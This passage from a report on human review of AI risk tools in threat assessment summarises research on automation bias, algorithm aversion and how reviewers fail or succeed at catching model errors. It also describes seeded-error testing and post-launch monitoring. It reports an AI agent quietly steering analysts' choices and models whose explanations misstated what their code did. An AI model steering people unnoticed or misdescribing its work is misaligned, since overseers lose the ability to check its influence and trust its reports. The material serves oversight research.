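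These rates make it possible to estimate how accurate a model must be before its advice helps. Suppose an assessor is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, changes answers as often as these physicians did, and makes errors unrelated to the model's. A model that was right 90% of the time would raise the assessor's accuracy to about 89%, and one that was right 60% of the time would lower it to about 76%. The model would have to be right about 69% of the time to leave the assessor's accuracy unchanged. Assessors might follow a poor model less often, but only if they could tell it was poor, and violence is too rare for them to learn this from outcomes.

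The same behaviour can look harmless or alarming depending on the denominator. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists adopted a wrong answer from the model, with harmful results, in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the model was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so this happened in 10% of the cases where it could have. The share of correct judgments lost could be higher still, because the pathologists would have got some of the 120 wrong anyway.

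*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) similarly reports that wrong advice overturned right judgments in 7% of assessments made with AI (38 of 560). In this study, pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue. They moved to the model's side of a clinical threshold only 67 times, so more than half of these changes were for the worse.

An agency that wants to measure this loss in its own staff will need many cases in which the model is wrong. The physicians' 35% loss, with 48 such decisions, has an uncertainty range of about 22% to 49%. A unit that handles 100 cases a year with a fairly good model might take years to collect 48 errors.

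### How rarely Spanish police changed the score

Spanish police use VioGén, an actuarial tool rather than a language model, to estimate whether a woman who reports violence by a partner will be attacked again. An officer asks the woman a series of questions and enters her answers, which a formula converts to a score from no risk to extreme risk. The officer then chooses protection measures linked to that score, from occasional discreet checks at the lowest levels to an alarm button at the highest.

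Officers can raise the score by hand if they think the danger is greater. A 2014 study found that they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. Ten years later, officials gave the same figure to The New York Times, whose investigation appears in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024).

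According to the investigation, about 8% of the women whom the formula rated at negligible risk and 14% of those at low risk reported being harmed again. Since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women after a VioGén assessment. In a judicial review of 98 of those killings, 55 of the women had scored negligible or low.

Most women who go to the police get low scores, so even a useful formula would leave many victims in that group, and the 55 killings are weaker evidence against the formula than they appear. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit that is very critical of the system, reports that only 3% of women score "medium" or above. If that held for the years covered by the judicial review, the other 43 killings came from a very small group, and the formula was separating cases fairly well. Eticas also found a consistent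 fault. Among the women who were killed, those without children had received lower scores than those with children. An officer who handles one case at a time would be unlikely to notice this pattern.

Nobody recorded what officers would have decided without the score, so the 95% figure cannot show how many correct judgments they abandoned because of it. To find out, officers who have not seen the scores or the outcomes could rate the 55 files from the facts known at the time. If they rate 30 of those women at higher risk than the score did, the score probably deprived some of them of protection. If they rate almost none higher, the problem was the questions or the lack of information. According to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), the government announced a major overhaul in January 2025, after officials faced questions about the system's effectiveness.

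### Judges and call screeners who made up their own minds

American judges have followed risk scores much less than Spanish police have. In the early 2000s, Virginia introduced a risk score for people convicted of drug offences, theft and fraud, so that the lowest-risk quarter of those bound for prison could receive other punishments. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, used court records to study how judges used it. High scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

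Judges departed from the risk scores partly because of the defendants' age. Young people reoffend more often, so they got high scores, but judges kept giving them lighter sentences. Courts traditionally do this because they consider the young less to blame. A researcher who counted only accurate predictions would record these decisions as errors, but the judges were also deciding what a 19-year-old deserved, which the score did not measure. Threat assessors likewise weigh more than risk when they choose a response, so an agency should not treat every departure from a rating as a mistake.

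In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when they set bail. Release without a money bond became the default for defendants at low or moderate risk. Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that judges were more likely to override that default for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants. Because the paper compared defendants in the same risk category, any racial bias in the score itself would have added to this disparity. Judges in counties with larger white populations also changed their practice more. Wired's *Algorithms Should've Made Courts More Fair. What Went Wrong?* (2019) reports that Black and white defendants were released without cash bail at similar rates before the law. Afterwards, the rate rose to a little over 25% for Black defendants and more than 35% for white defendants.

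In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff who overrode a scoring tool often had good reason. These screeners answer calls about suspected child abuse and neglect and decide which reports to investigate. Since 2016, the tool has given them a score from 1 to 20 based on the family's public records. At the highest scores, a screener needs a supervisor's approval to leave a report uninvestigated. For a time, a technical fault fed wrong information into the calculation, so some of the scores they saw were too high or too low.

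Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and compared the screeners' decisions with both those and the scores they had been shown. Screeners had changed their behaviour after the tool arrived, so they were paying attention to it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. Although they didn't know about the fault, they had heard the caller and could look up the family's history, and they seem to have become cautious when a score didn't fit what they knew.

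A later study of the same county supports this. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that following the tool alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which Black and white children were referred for investigation. The workers' decisions reduced the gap to 9%. Human discretion widened a racial gap in Kentucky and narrowed one in Allegheny County, so an agency cannot assume that letting staff override a tool will make its decisions fairer or less fair.

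### Experiments with scores and stereotypes

Field studies can't easily separate the effect of a score from everything else that changes when an agency adopts one. Ben Green and Yiling Chen used online experiments to isolate that effect. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), 554 members of the public predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. Those who saw a risk tool's prediction were more accurate than those who did not, but less accurate than the tool alone. Participants could not tell how accurate they or the tool were. They also responded to the tool differently by race, raising their estimates more for Black defendants and lowering them more for white ones.

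In a larger experiment, Green and Chen (2021) asked 2,140 people to make decisions as well as predictions. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* reports that seeing a risk score changed how much weight people gave to risk. In the bail task, participants who saw the score reacted more strongly to any increase in the risk they perceived, which widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9%. In a task about government home loans, the score made participants more cautious and reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%. A prominent rating could likewise lead a threat assessment team to give less weight to other considerations, such as whether a boy will lose his school place, even when the rating is accurate.

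The participants in both studies were members of the public. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, alongside other information that cast doubt on it. They did not rely more on the algorithm than on the expert in any of the experiments. Some of the deference that researchers attribute to machines may therefore be deference to advice of any kind.

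In the second experiment, with 904 people, participants were more willing to follow a negative prediction when it matched a stereotype about the ethnic group of the person being assessed, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not find this effect. It took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect could return as memories fade. Alternatively, officials may be more careful than the public.

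### Physicians given wrong advice by a language model

A language model can supply a diagnosis, reasons and a reply to objections, as well as the number or label that a score provides. In a trial in the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate the models' output critically. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

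*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Physicians given error-free advice named the right diagnosis as their top choice in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given flawed advice.

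These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the adjusted loss on those cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*, only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read a wrong recommendation was probably larger.

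However, the trial had no group without advice. Some physicians in the second group may have failed a case because they lacked the help that the first group received, and would have failed it alone too. The trial therefore measures how much worse physicians did when the advice contained errors, but not how many correct judgments they gave up. A simulated study of 223 health professionals made the comparison with unaided work for AI support in general. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that wrong support made these professionals significantly less accurate than they were unaided.

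People who follow wrong advice may feel no less certain. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* tested a decision-support system with experienced and inexperienced clinicians. The clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the system was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. They were somewhat more confident with the system on, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and their confidence did not match the system's accuracy. A supervisor may therefore learn little from asking an assessor "Are you sure?"

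### Analysts who adopted a coin-flip preference

Many decisions in a threat assessment have no single right answer. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin studied choices of this kind. They asked 50 professional analysts to use Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming and data work, to estimate whether an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative. The analysts then had to recommend expanding or ending the programme.

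*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the task's four choices of method, each with two defensible options. One was whether to measure success by crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips. The agent had instructions to argue honestly, not alter the data, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

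In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026), a coin flip decided which of two options the agent suggested to analysts. The analysts chose the suggested option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance, so reversing the suggestion changed the share choosing a given option by 72 percentage points. The agent's influence was strongest on what to measure, where 92% of the analysts followed it.

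KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on a German technology site, reports that the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position in 77% of decisions. Many analysts probably had no view yet, but even those who had already chosen an option switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. In 39% of decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

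Their own accounts gave little sign of this. When they had to justify their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. About half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. A supervisor reading their explanations would have seen informed professional judgment and had no reason to ask where it came from.

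The coin flip had a smaller effect on the final recommendation, moving it by 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But the agent's assigned preferences on the four choices of method predicted 82% of the recommendations correctly, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. That analysis was exploratory and needs repeating, but a plausible explanation is that once someone accepts a way of measuring success, that choice largely determines what they recommend.

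Neither option was wrong and the analysts would not have done better alone, so this is not automation bias in the strict sense. It could still matter a great deal in threat assessment. Acklin and Kupper reached different but defensible conclusions about online dependence in the TRAP-18 case. If a model proposes its reading first, most assessors may adopt it on item after item. A reviewer who looks for errors won't find any, and the agency will lose the disagreement from which it would have learned that the case was uncertain.

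The effect may be weaker in practice. The agent had instructions to take a side. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to the subject, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience. An assessor with 15 years of threat cases may have firmer opinions. Herdağdelen and colleagues also registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. However, an agent with no assigned preference chose the same five options in 91% of test runs. Models therefore have their own leanings, which could push every assessor who uses the same model in the same direction.

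Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) presents the results as a challenge to the assumption that experts who delegate work to an agent still make the important decisions. The findings are awkward for Anthropic, which sells the agent and wants customers to trust it with expert work, so commercial bias is a less likely explanation for them.

### When professionals reject good advice

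Professionals can also lose accuracy by ignoring a model that is right. In a 2024 trial, 50 American physicians worked through written cases, half with GPT-4 and half with only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it, so the physicians with access to GPT-4 seem not to have used most of the help it could offer.

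*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) leaves more than one explanation open. Physicians may have dismissed good answers from the model, or they may never have received them, because they had to write their own prompts, whereas the researchers wrote the prompts when the model worked alone.

Later trials have been more encouraging. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes one in which physicians using GPT-4 managed patients' care better but took longer. In another, from 2026, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second. But physicians working with AI did not automatically do better than the AI alone in either trial.

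Medical Economics, a trade magazine for physicians, reports that a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies reached much the same conclusion. It also describes algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate. About three-quarters of studies on the subject have found it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts.

Overrides improve accuracy only if most of them correct the model's errors. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 80 of 100 cases and the assessors override 20 of its answers. If they choose those 20 at random, they will correct about 4 errors and spoil about 16 right answers, and accuracy will fall from 80% to about 68%. If 15 of the 20 overrides correct errors, accuracy will rise to 90%. A supervisor who only counts overrides cannot tell these two outcomes apart.

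The medical trials used cases with agreed diagnoses, so researchers knew that the model was usually right. These trials don't show that threat assessors should simply defer to a model, because nobody has comparable evidence that a language model can predict who will commit violence. In Farber's study, the models rated risk higher than trained experts did. Until such evidence exists, an assessor who rejects a model's high rating may be showing either algorithm aversion or sound judgment.

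### What makes people defer or resist

Workload is the most obvious explanation for why assessors might defer to the model, but the evidence is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not change how often pathology experts gave up a right answer, which stayed at about 7%, but it did push their estimates further from the truth when they gave one up. The difficulty of checking an output may matter more than time pressure. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. An assessor can check a flagged direct threat by reading one message, but has to read the whole file to check a finding of "no sign of fixation".

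Limited attention affects even conscientious people. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review of aviation, medicine and the military, which attributed excessive reliance on automated advice to how people divide their attention. An assessor who has found the model reliable on thirty files has good reason to focus on other work, and may then miss an error in the thirty-first.

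Fear of blame can push people towards a recommendation whether or not they believe it. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright's later study of Kentucky bail decisions, compared cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. Lenient recommendations made judges more lenient, and Albright's explanation is that they protected judges from blame if a released defendant went on to commit a crime. A model's high rating could make a threat assessor more cautious, because an assessor who lowers it takes personal responsibility for any attack that follows, while keeping a harmless man under supervision for six months is unlikely to draw complaints. Assessors will therefore probably correct ratings that are too low more readily than ratings that are too high.

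An agency's rules add to this pressure. Screeners in Allegheny County could accept a very high score on their own but needed a supervisor to reject it. Zhang and Coston cite interviews with child-welfare workers, whose use of a tool's advice depended on such organisational pressures, their knowledge of the family, and whether they thought the tool was predicting what they had to decide.

Experience protects people from some errors but not others. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

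| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as the others, but still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. The most skilled mammogram readers were also the ones who missed more of the difficult cancers with detection software than without it, and experts are the most prone to algorithm aversion. Experience can also make it harder to admit being influenced. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which estate agents with years of practice followed a manipulated asking price as closely as students did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while most of the agents denied it.

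Reasons and sources can make a wrong answer more persuasive. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which a biased AI model lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations of its decisions did not prevent the drop. Language models' explanations sound confident, which could make the problem worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had directly tested whether it does.

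In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians rated whether each source supported the model's answer, much as a threat assessor would check a summary that links each claim to the file. When the model was wrong and the physician had initially been right, physicians who thought none of the sources supported the model kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions. Those who thought at least one source supported it kept their answer in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and physicians who were already wavering may have judged the sources more generously.

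Information from outside the system seems to be the best protection. Allegheny's screeners had heard the caller's voice and could open the family's records, so they could tell when a score did not fit the case. The analysts in Anthropic's study had only the data set and the agent, and knew nothing about the farms.

A language model can take away this protection if it writes both the summary and the rating. Suppose a model overlooks Hale's statement that he sold his shotgun, leaves it out of the summary and then rates him as high risk partly because he owns a gun. An assessor who reads only the summary will find that it supports the rating.

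## Designing the human review and testing whether it works

An assessor can catch a model's mistake only by comparing its output with something else, such as the original file or a judgment they have already made. Agencies can organise the work to require this comparison. Researchers have tried several ways of doing this, often with disappointing results, so an agency also needs to test whether its own reviewers catch errors.

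### Judging the case first

The most obvious safeguard is to have people record their own judgment before they see the machine's. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) gave 150 people in Spain three criminal cases with witness statements, along with assessments of guilt that supposedly came from an AI system. In the last case, the assessment contradicted the witnesses. Of the participants who judged this defendant before seeing the assessment, 66% reached the right verdict, compared with 37% of those who saw it first.

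Most of the benefit disappeared once the people who had judged first saw the AI's wrong assessment and had to confirm or change their judgment. Only 32 of the 74 (43%) then gave the right answer, compared with 34% of people who saw the assessment at the start, and the difference could be chance. Just 10 of the 74 accepted the AI's answer, while the other 32 settled on a "medium" probability of guilt. In a threat assessment, a similar shift to "moderate" could be mistaken for caution.

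The recorded judgment is still useful because comparing it with the final one shows how much the assessor relied on the model. Researchers call this arrangement the Judge-Advisor System, according to *More Isn't Always Better* (2026). An agency could collect the same data from everyday casework by adding one entry per case.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested both orders with a language model in *From Tool to Teammate*. Seventy American physicians worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its assessment with theirs. Physicians who saw the model's opinion first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be chance. Without the model, physicians scored 75%. Those who saw the model's opinion first scored about 9 percentage points higher than those who answered first on the final diagnosis and next steps. But the model alone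 scored 87%, so these physicians had an unusually good adviser, and seeing good advice early does little harm.

The physicians' answers also influenced the model in the trial, although it had instructions to analyse each case independently before considering them. In a sample of cases where it had received those answers, its own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not received them. An agency that wants an independent second opinion should therefore withhold the assessor's judgment from the model until it has finished its own analysis.

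### Explanations, forced reflection and evidence without a rating

Some designs interrupt people so that they have to think before accepting an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where a doctor might have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) compared such designs with ordinary explanations of the AI's advice. Participants had to find the ingredient in a meal that contained the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement. The table shows how often they found the right ingredient:

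| | No AI | AI with explanations | AI with forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forced reflection helped people correctly answer some questions that they got wrong with explanations, but people who never saw the AI's advice still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy was about the same with forced reflection as with explanations. Participants found the system more complex when it forced them to reflect, and those who enjoy demanding thought benefited more than the rest. A design tested on enthusiastic volunteers may not help a tired assessor as much.

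Explanations can even increase reliance on a model. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), people estimated sale prices with an AI's help. Some also saw SHAP explanations, a standard type that shows how much each fact pushed the AI's estimate up or down. These tended to draw people's estimates closer to the AI's. Adding an explanation of what the AI could contribute to the person's own judgment did not increase this effect.

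Another option is for the model to give no rating. For each item on the TRAP-18, it could list the passages that might be relevant, and the assessor would mark the item. The assessor's judgment would then not be influenced by a rating from the model. There is little direct evidence for this design. The model could also still leave out a decisive passage, such as Hale's statement that he sold his shotgun.

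Agencies can also warn their staff that the AI can make errors. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias. The participants were non-experts doing a simulated medical task, so the effect on experienced assessors could be smaller.

### Reasons for agreeing, and a second reader

Many agencies ask staff to justify overruling a tool but not following it, which makes agreement the easier choice. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar imbalance with 2,784 people, who checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Some participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one, while others only had to mark it wrong. Those with the extra work rejected fewer figures and missed more errors.

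They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse. But for a threat assessment team, overlooking a serious error may matter far more than rechecking a sound statement.

If reviewers also had to give reasons for agreeing, agreeing and disagreeing would take more similar effort, although Beck and colleagues did not test this. The reasons also need to come from the case, because when the analysts in Anthropic's study had to justify their choices, most repeated the agent's arguments. A better form would require reviewers to cite, from the original file, the passage that best supports the rating and the strongest fact against it.

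The choice of reviewer may matter as much as the form. Participants who were more sceptical of AI missed fewer errors. The chance of a small bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect.

For serious outcomes, such as a referral to police or closing a case that began with a direct threat, an agency can add a second reader. Suppose each of two assessors misses 20 of 100 dangerous cases. If they work independently, they will miss only about 4 of the same cases. Now suppose they read the same summary, and it omits the decisive fact in 15 of the 100 cases. Each assessor still misses 20, but they now have about 15 misses in common. The second reader should therefore start from the file, without seeing the model's output or the first assessor's rating.

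Beck and colleagues point out that agreement between people who saw the same suggestion is weak evidence that they are right. The agency also has to decide what happens when the readers disagree. If either reader can trigger a referral, two independent readers who each wrongly flag 10% of harmless people will together flag 19%. Sending disagreements to a case conference avoids some of these false alarms but takes more time.

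### How many cases one person can check

Suppose an office produces 200 summaries a day and each takes five minutes to check. Checking them all takes 1,000 minutes, or almost 17 hours. If a reviewer can concentrate for six hours a day, the office needs three reviewers. A single reviewer would have less than two minutes for each summary. Giving 40 of the cases a second five-minute check would add more than three hours.

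If 9% of the summaries are flawed, as in the Home Office trial, the office produces about 18 flawed ones a day. Reviewers who catch 80% of them will let about four through. Rushed reviewers will probably let more through, since time pressure moved the pathology experts' estimates in *Stuck on Suggestions* closer to the AI's. After allowing for other differences, Beck and colleagues found that people who spent longer on the task overlooked fewer errors but also changed more correct answers.

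A limit on caseload works only if the agency decides in advance what happens when a reviewer reaches it. The remaining cases could wait, or go to an assessor who works from the file without a summary. If the agency can do neither, it should produce fewer summaries, because reviewers have been saving time on reading files by skipping the checks.

### Does human review make bad tools acceptable?

Ben Green, who ran the experiments on risk scores with Yiling Chen, doubts that better review can solve the problem. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and argued that people generally cannot provide the protection these policies promise. Green also argued that the promise makes it easier for agencies to adopt tools that would otherwise be unacceptable.

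One of Green's examples is the Loomis case, in which Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores. The court relied on judges' discretion to guard against errors in the scores, and upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without them. Green replies that a score has no purpose unless it can change sentences, and that it must be good enough to do so. If an agency expects its staff to overrule a tool frequently, it should improve the tool or stop using it.

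Green also argues that oversight shifts blame from the people who chose the tool to those who use it. Detroit police arrested a Black man after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief, who had also admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigative work. An assessor who signs off a model's rating could likewise be blamed for the model's error.

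People do sometimes catch a tool's errors. Green acknowledges that staff in Allegheny County did, accepts that recording a judgment before seeing the tool's output can help, and leaves open how much improvement is possible. But the county's screeners had information that the tool lacked, and many reviewers have no such information.

Removing the person can also make decisions worse. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised whether a judge saw a risk tool's recommendation before choosing between cash bail and release without payment. Seeing the recommendation did not make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate. But automatically following either the tool or the language model Llama 3 would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. These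 results are interim, but they support keeping the judge and give the county little reason to keep the tool.

Green's strongest point is that an agency that names human review as its main safeguard should be able to show how many errors its reviewers catch. Even a high catch rate would not settle who is to blame for the errors reviewers miss, since the agency's leaders chose the tool and decided how much time reviewers would have.

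### Comparing the assessor, the model and both together

An agency should compare three arrangements on the same cases: the assessor alone, the model alone, and the assessor with the model. An agency that tested only assessors with the model and found them 82% accurate would not know whether they would have scored 75% or 90% without the model.

Assessors who see a case twice will remember it, so the agency can randomly divide them into two groups. One group judges the odd-numbered cases with the model and the even-numbered ones without it, and the other group does the reverse. This works well for closed or invented cases where an expert panel has agreed on the correct codes.

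Live cases are harder, because an intervention hides what would have happened without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues found a way round part of this problem. Suppose chance decides which 1,000 cases assessors judge with the model's rating and which 1,000 they judge without it. The figures are invented:

| | Without the rating | With the rating |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention, violence follows | 20 | 15 |
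| No intervention, no violence | 780 | 755 |
| Intervention | 200 | 230 |

Random assignment should give both groups about the same number of people who would be harmless if left alone. Assessors with the rating left 25 fewer of those people alone, so they must have intervened with 25 more. By the same reasoning, they intervened with 5 more people who would otherwise have become violent. The agency can work this out without knowing which of the 230 people would have become violent. It can then decide whether reaching 5 more dangerous people justifies 25 more unnecessary interventions.

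The method assumes that the rating affects what happens only by changing the assessor's decision. An assessor who told the person about a high rating would break that assumption. Differences as small as those in the table could also be due to chance, so a real trial would need many more cases.

The design of a trial can change how people behave. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models judges who follow a tool more often when it appears in a larger share of their cases. If assessors behave the same way, a trial that shows the rating in half the cases will underestimate how often they defer to it once it appears in all of them.

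### Planting errors for reviewers to find

A seeded error is a mistake that the agency puts into test material to see whether reviewers catch it. The agency gets results in weeks and knows exactly what the reviewers should have found.

How often reviewers catch an error depends on its kind. Participants in the emissions experiment caught 82% of simple slips such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the rules for what counted. A threat assessment test made up of wrong dates would therefore overstate how well reviewers catch errors. The test should also include omitted denials, hearsay presented as first-hand evidence, and TRAP-18 marks that misapply a definition, such as counting a grievance as "pathway".

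A perfect score on a small test proves less than it seems to. If reviewers miss 5% of errors in the long run, the chance that they miss none of 60 is:

0.95^60 ≈ 0.046, or about 5%

A team that misses none of 60 errors could still have a true miss rate of up to about 5%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. When there are no misses, dividing 3 by the number of errors in the test gives a quick estimate of this upper limit. No misses in 300 would lower the limit to 1%, while a single miss in 60 would raise it to about 8%. These limits apply to each kind of error separately, so a test with 60 wrong dates doesn't measure how often the team misses omissions.

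The test should also include sound summaries, because a reviewer could otherwise catch every planted error by rejecting everything. Staff should know that the agency runs such tests but not which items are part of them. The agency can use invented or closed cases that look like current work, so that planted errors never affect a real person. It should keep planted errors fairly rare, because people who expect a mistake in every other file will search harder than usual.

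### Why outcomes are slow evidence

Seeded errors test whether reviewers can correct a summary or a code, but not whether the final judgment predicts violence. Testing that requires data on outcomes. If 1 case in 500 ends in serious violence, an agency needs 50,000 cases to observe 100 such outcomes, which would take 50 years for a team that handles 1,000 cases a year.

Even 100 outcomes would give only a rough estimate of sensitivity. If the assessors and the model together had identified 80 of those 100 people, their true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 71% to 87%. Several agencies could pool their cases to reach 100 outcomes sooner, but only if they define violence the same way and use the same version of the model.

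### When help makes people look safe

People who received help may look low-risk in the records because the help worked. More cases would not solve this problem, which Zhang and Coston call decision dependency.

Suppose 1,000 people have the same recorded features, and 20% of them would become violent without help. A team helps 900 of them, which cuts their risk to 5%, so 45 become violent. Of the 100 who get no help, 20 become violent. The total is 65 in 1,000, or 6.5%. A model trained on the records of all 1,000 would rate such people as fairly low risk. If the team then stopped helping such people, it could expect 200 in a similar group of 1,000 to become violent.

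The team wants to know the risk if it does nothing. Let X stand for a person's recorded features, and let Y be 1 if violence follows and 0 if it does not. Y(0) is the outcome that would follow without intervention. The target is:

E[Y(0) | X]

This is the expected outcome without intervention for people with features X, which is 20% here. An ordinary model trained on all the records estimates E[Y | X], which is 6.5%.

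The simplest remedy is to train the model only on people who received no intervention. In the example, that gives the correct figure of 20%, but only because the 100 people without help were otherwise like the 900 with it. Real assessors tend to help the people who worry them most, sometimes for reasons they never write down, such as a man's manner in an interview. The people they leave alone may therefore be safer than others with similar records. If so, the model will underestimate everyone else's risk. The remedy also works only if some people of every kind received no intervention. If a team always acts on a direct threat, it has no record of what happens when nobody does.

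Zhang and Coston tested whether language models notice the problem when someone asks them to build a prediction tool. Eleven models from OpenAI and Anthropic received a description of the task and data, with ten example records, and wrote the code for the tool. The tasks concerned child welfare, healthcare costs and earnings after job training. Seven versions of the instructions gave different amounts of guidance, and the researchers collected 9,240 responses. The table shows how often the code aimed at the right target, with six models tested in August 2026 and five newer ones available in September:

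| Guidance in the instructions | Models | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Earlier | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| None | Newer | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| How interventions affect outcomes, in plain words | Earlier | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| How interventions affect outcomes, in plain words | Newer | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Exact target, assumption and method | Earlier | 99% | 100% | 99% |
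| Exact target, assumption and method | Newer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, nearly always solved the problem when the instructions described it. Without that description, they usually missed it in child welfare, the task closest to threat assessment. They may have done better on employment because the data come from a well-known study that researchers have often used to discuss this issue.

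The text accompanying the code was not a reliable guide to it. In 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses without guidance, the text mentioned the problem but the code did not deal with it. Most of those responses did state that the code predicted outcomes under past decisions. An agency should therefore have someone check which records the code uses for training, as Zhang and Coston recommend. That person should also ask whether the method's assumptions are plausible. Even when the newer models were instructed to use only records of people who had no intervention, just 21% of the responses that did so named an assumption behind the method.

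Zhang and Coston did not run the code, and they used synthetic or altered public data. They also studied models that write prediction software, not models that rate people. But decision dependency can also mislead an agency that tests a model's ratings against old files. If the model rates a man as high risk and a team helped him in time, he will appear in the results as a false alarm.

### Monitoring the model after launch

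A good test result applies only to the version of the model that the agency tested. In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out that hospitals may not know when a vendor has updated a model. A threat assessment team could have the same problem. Its contract should require notice of updates, and the team should rerun a fixed set of test cases before using a new version. Running a few of those cases every week might also reveal unannounced changes.

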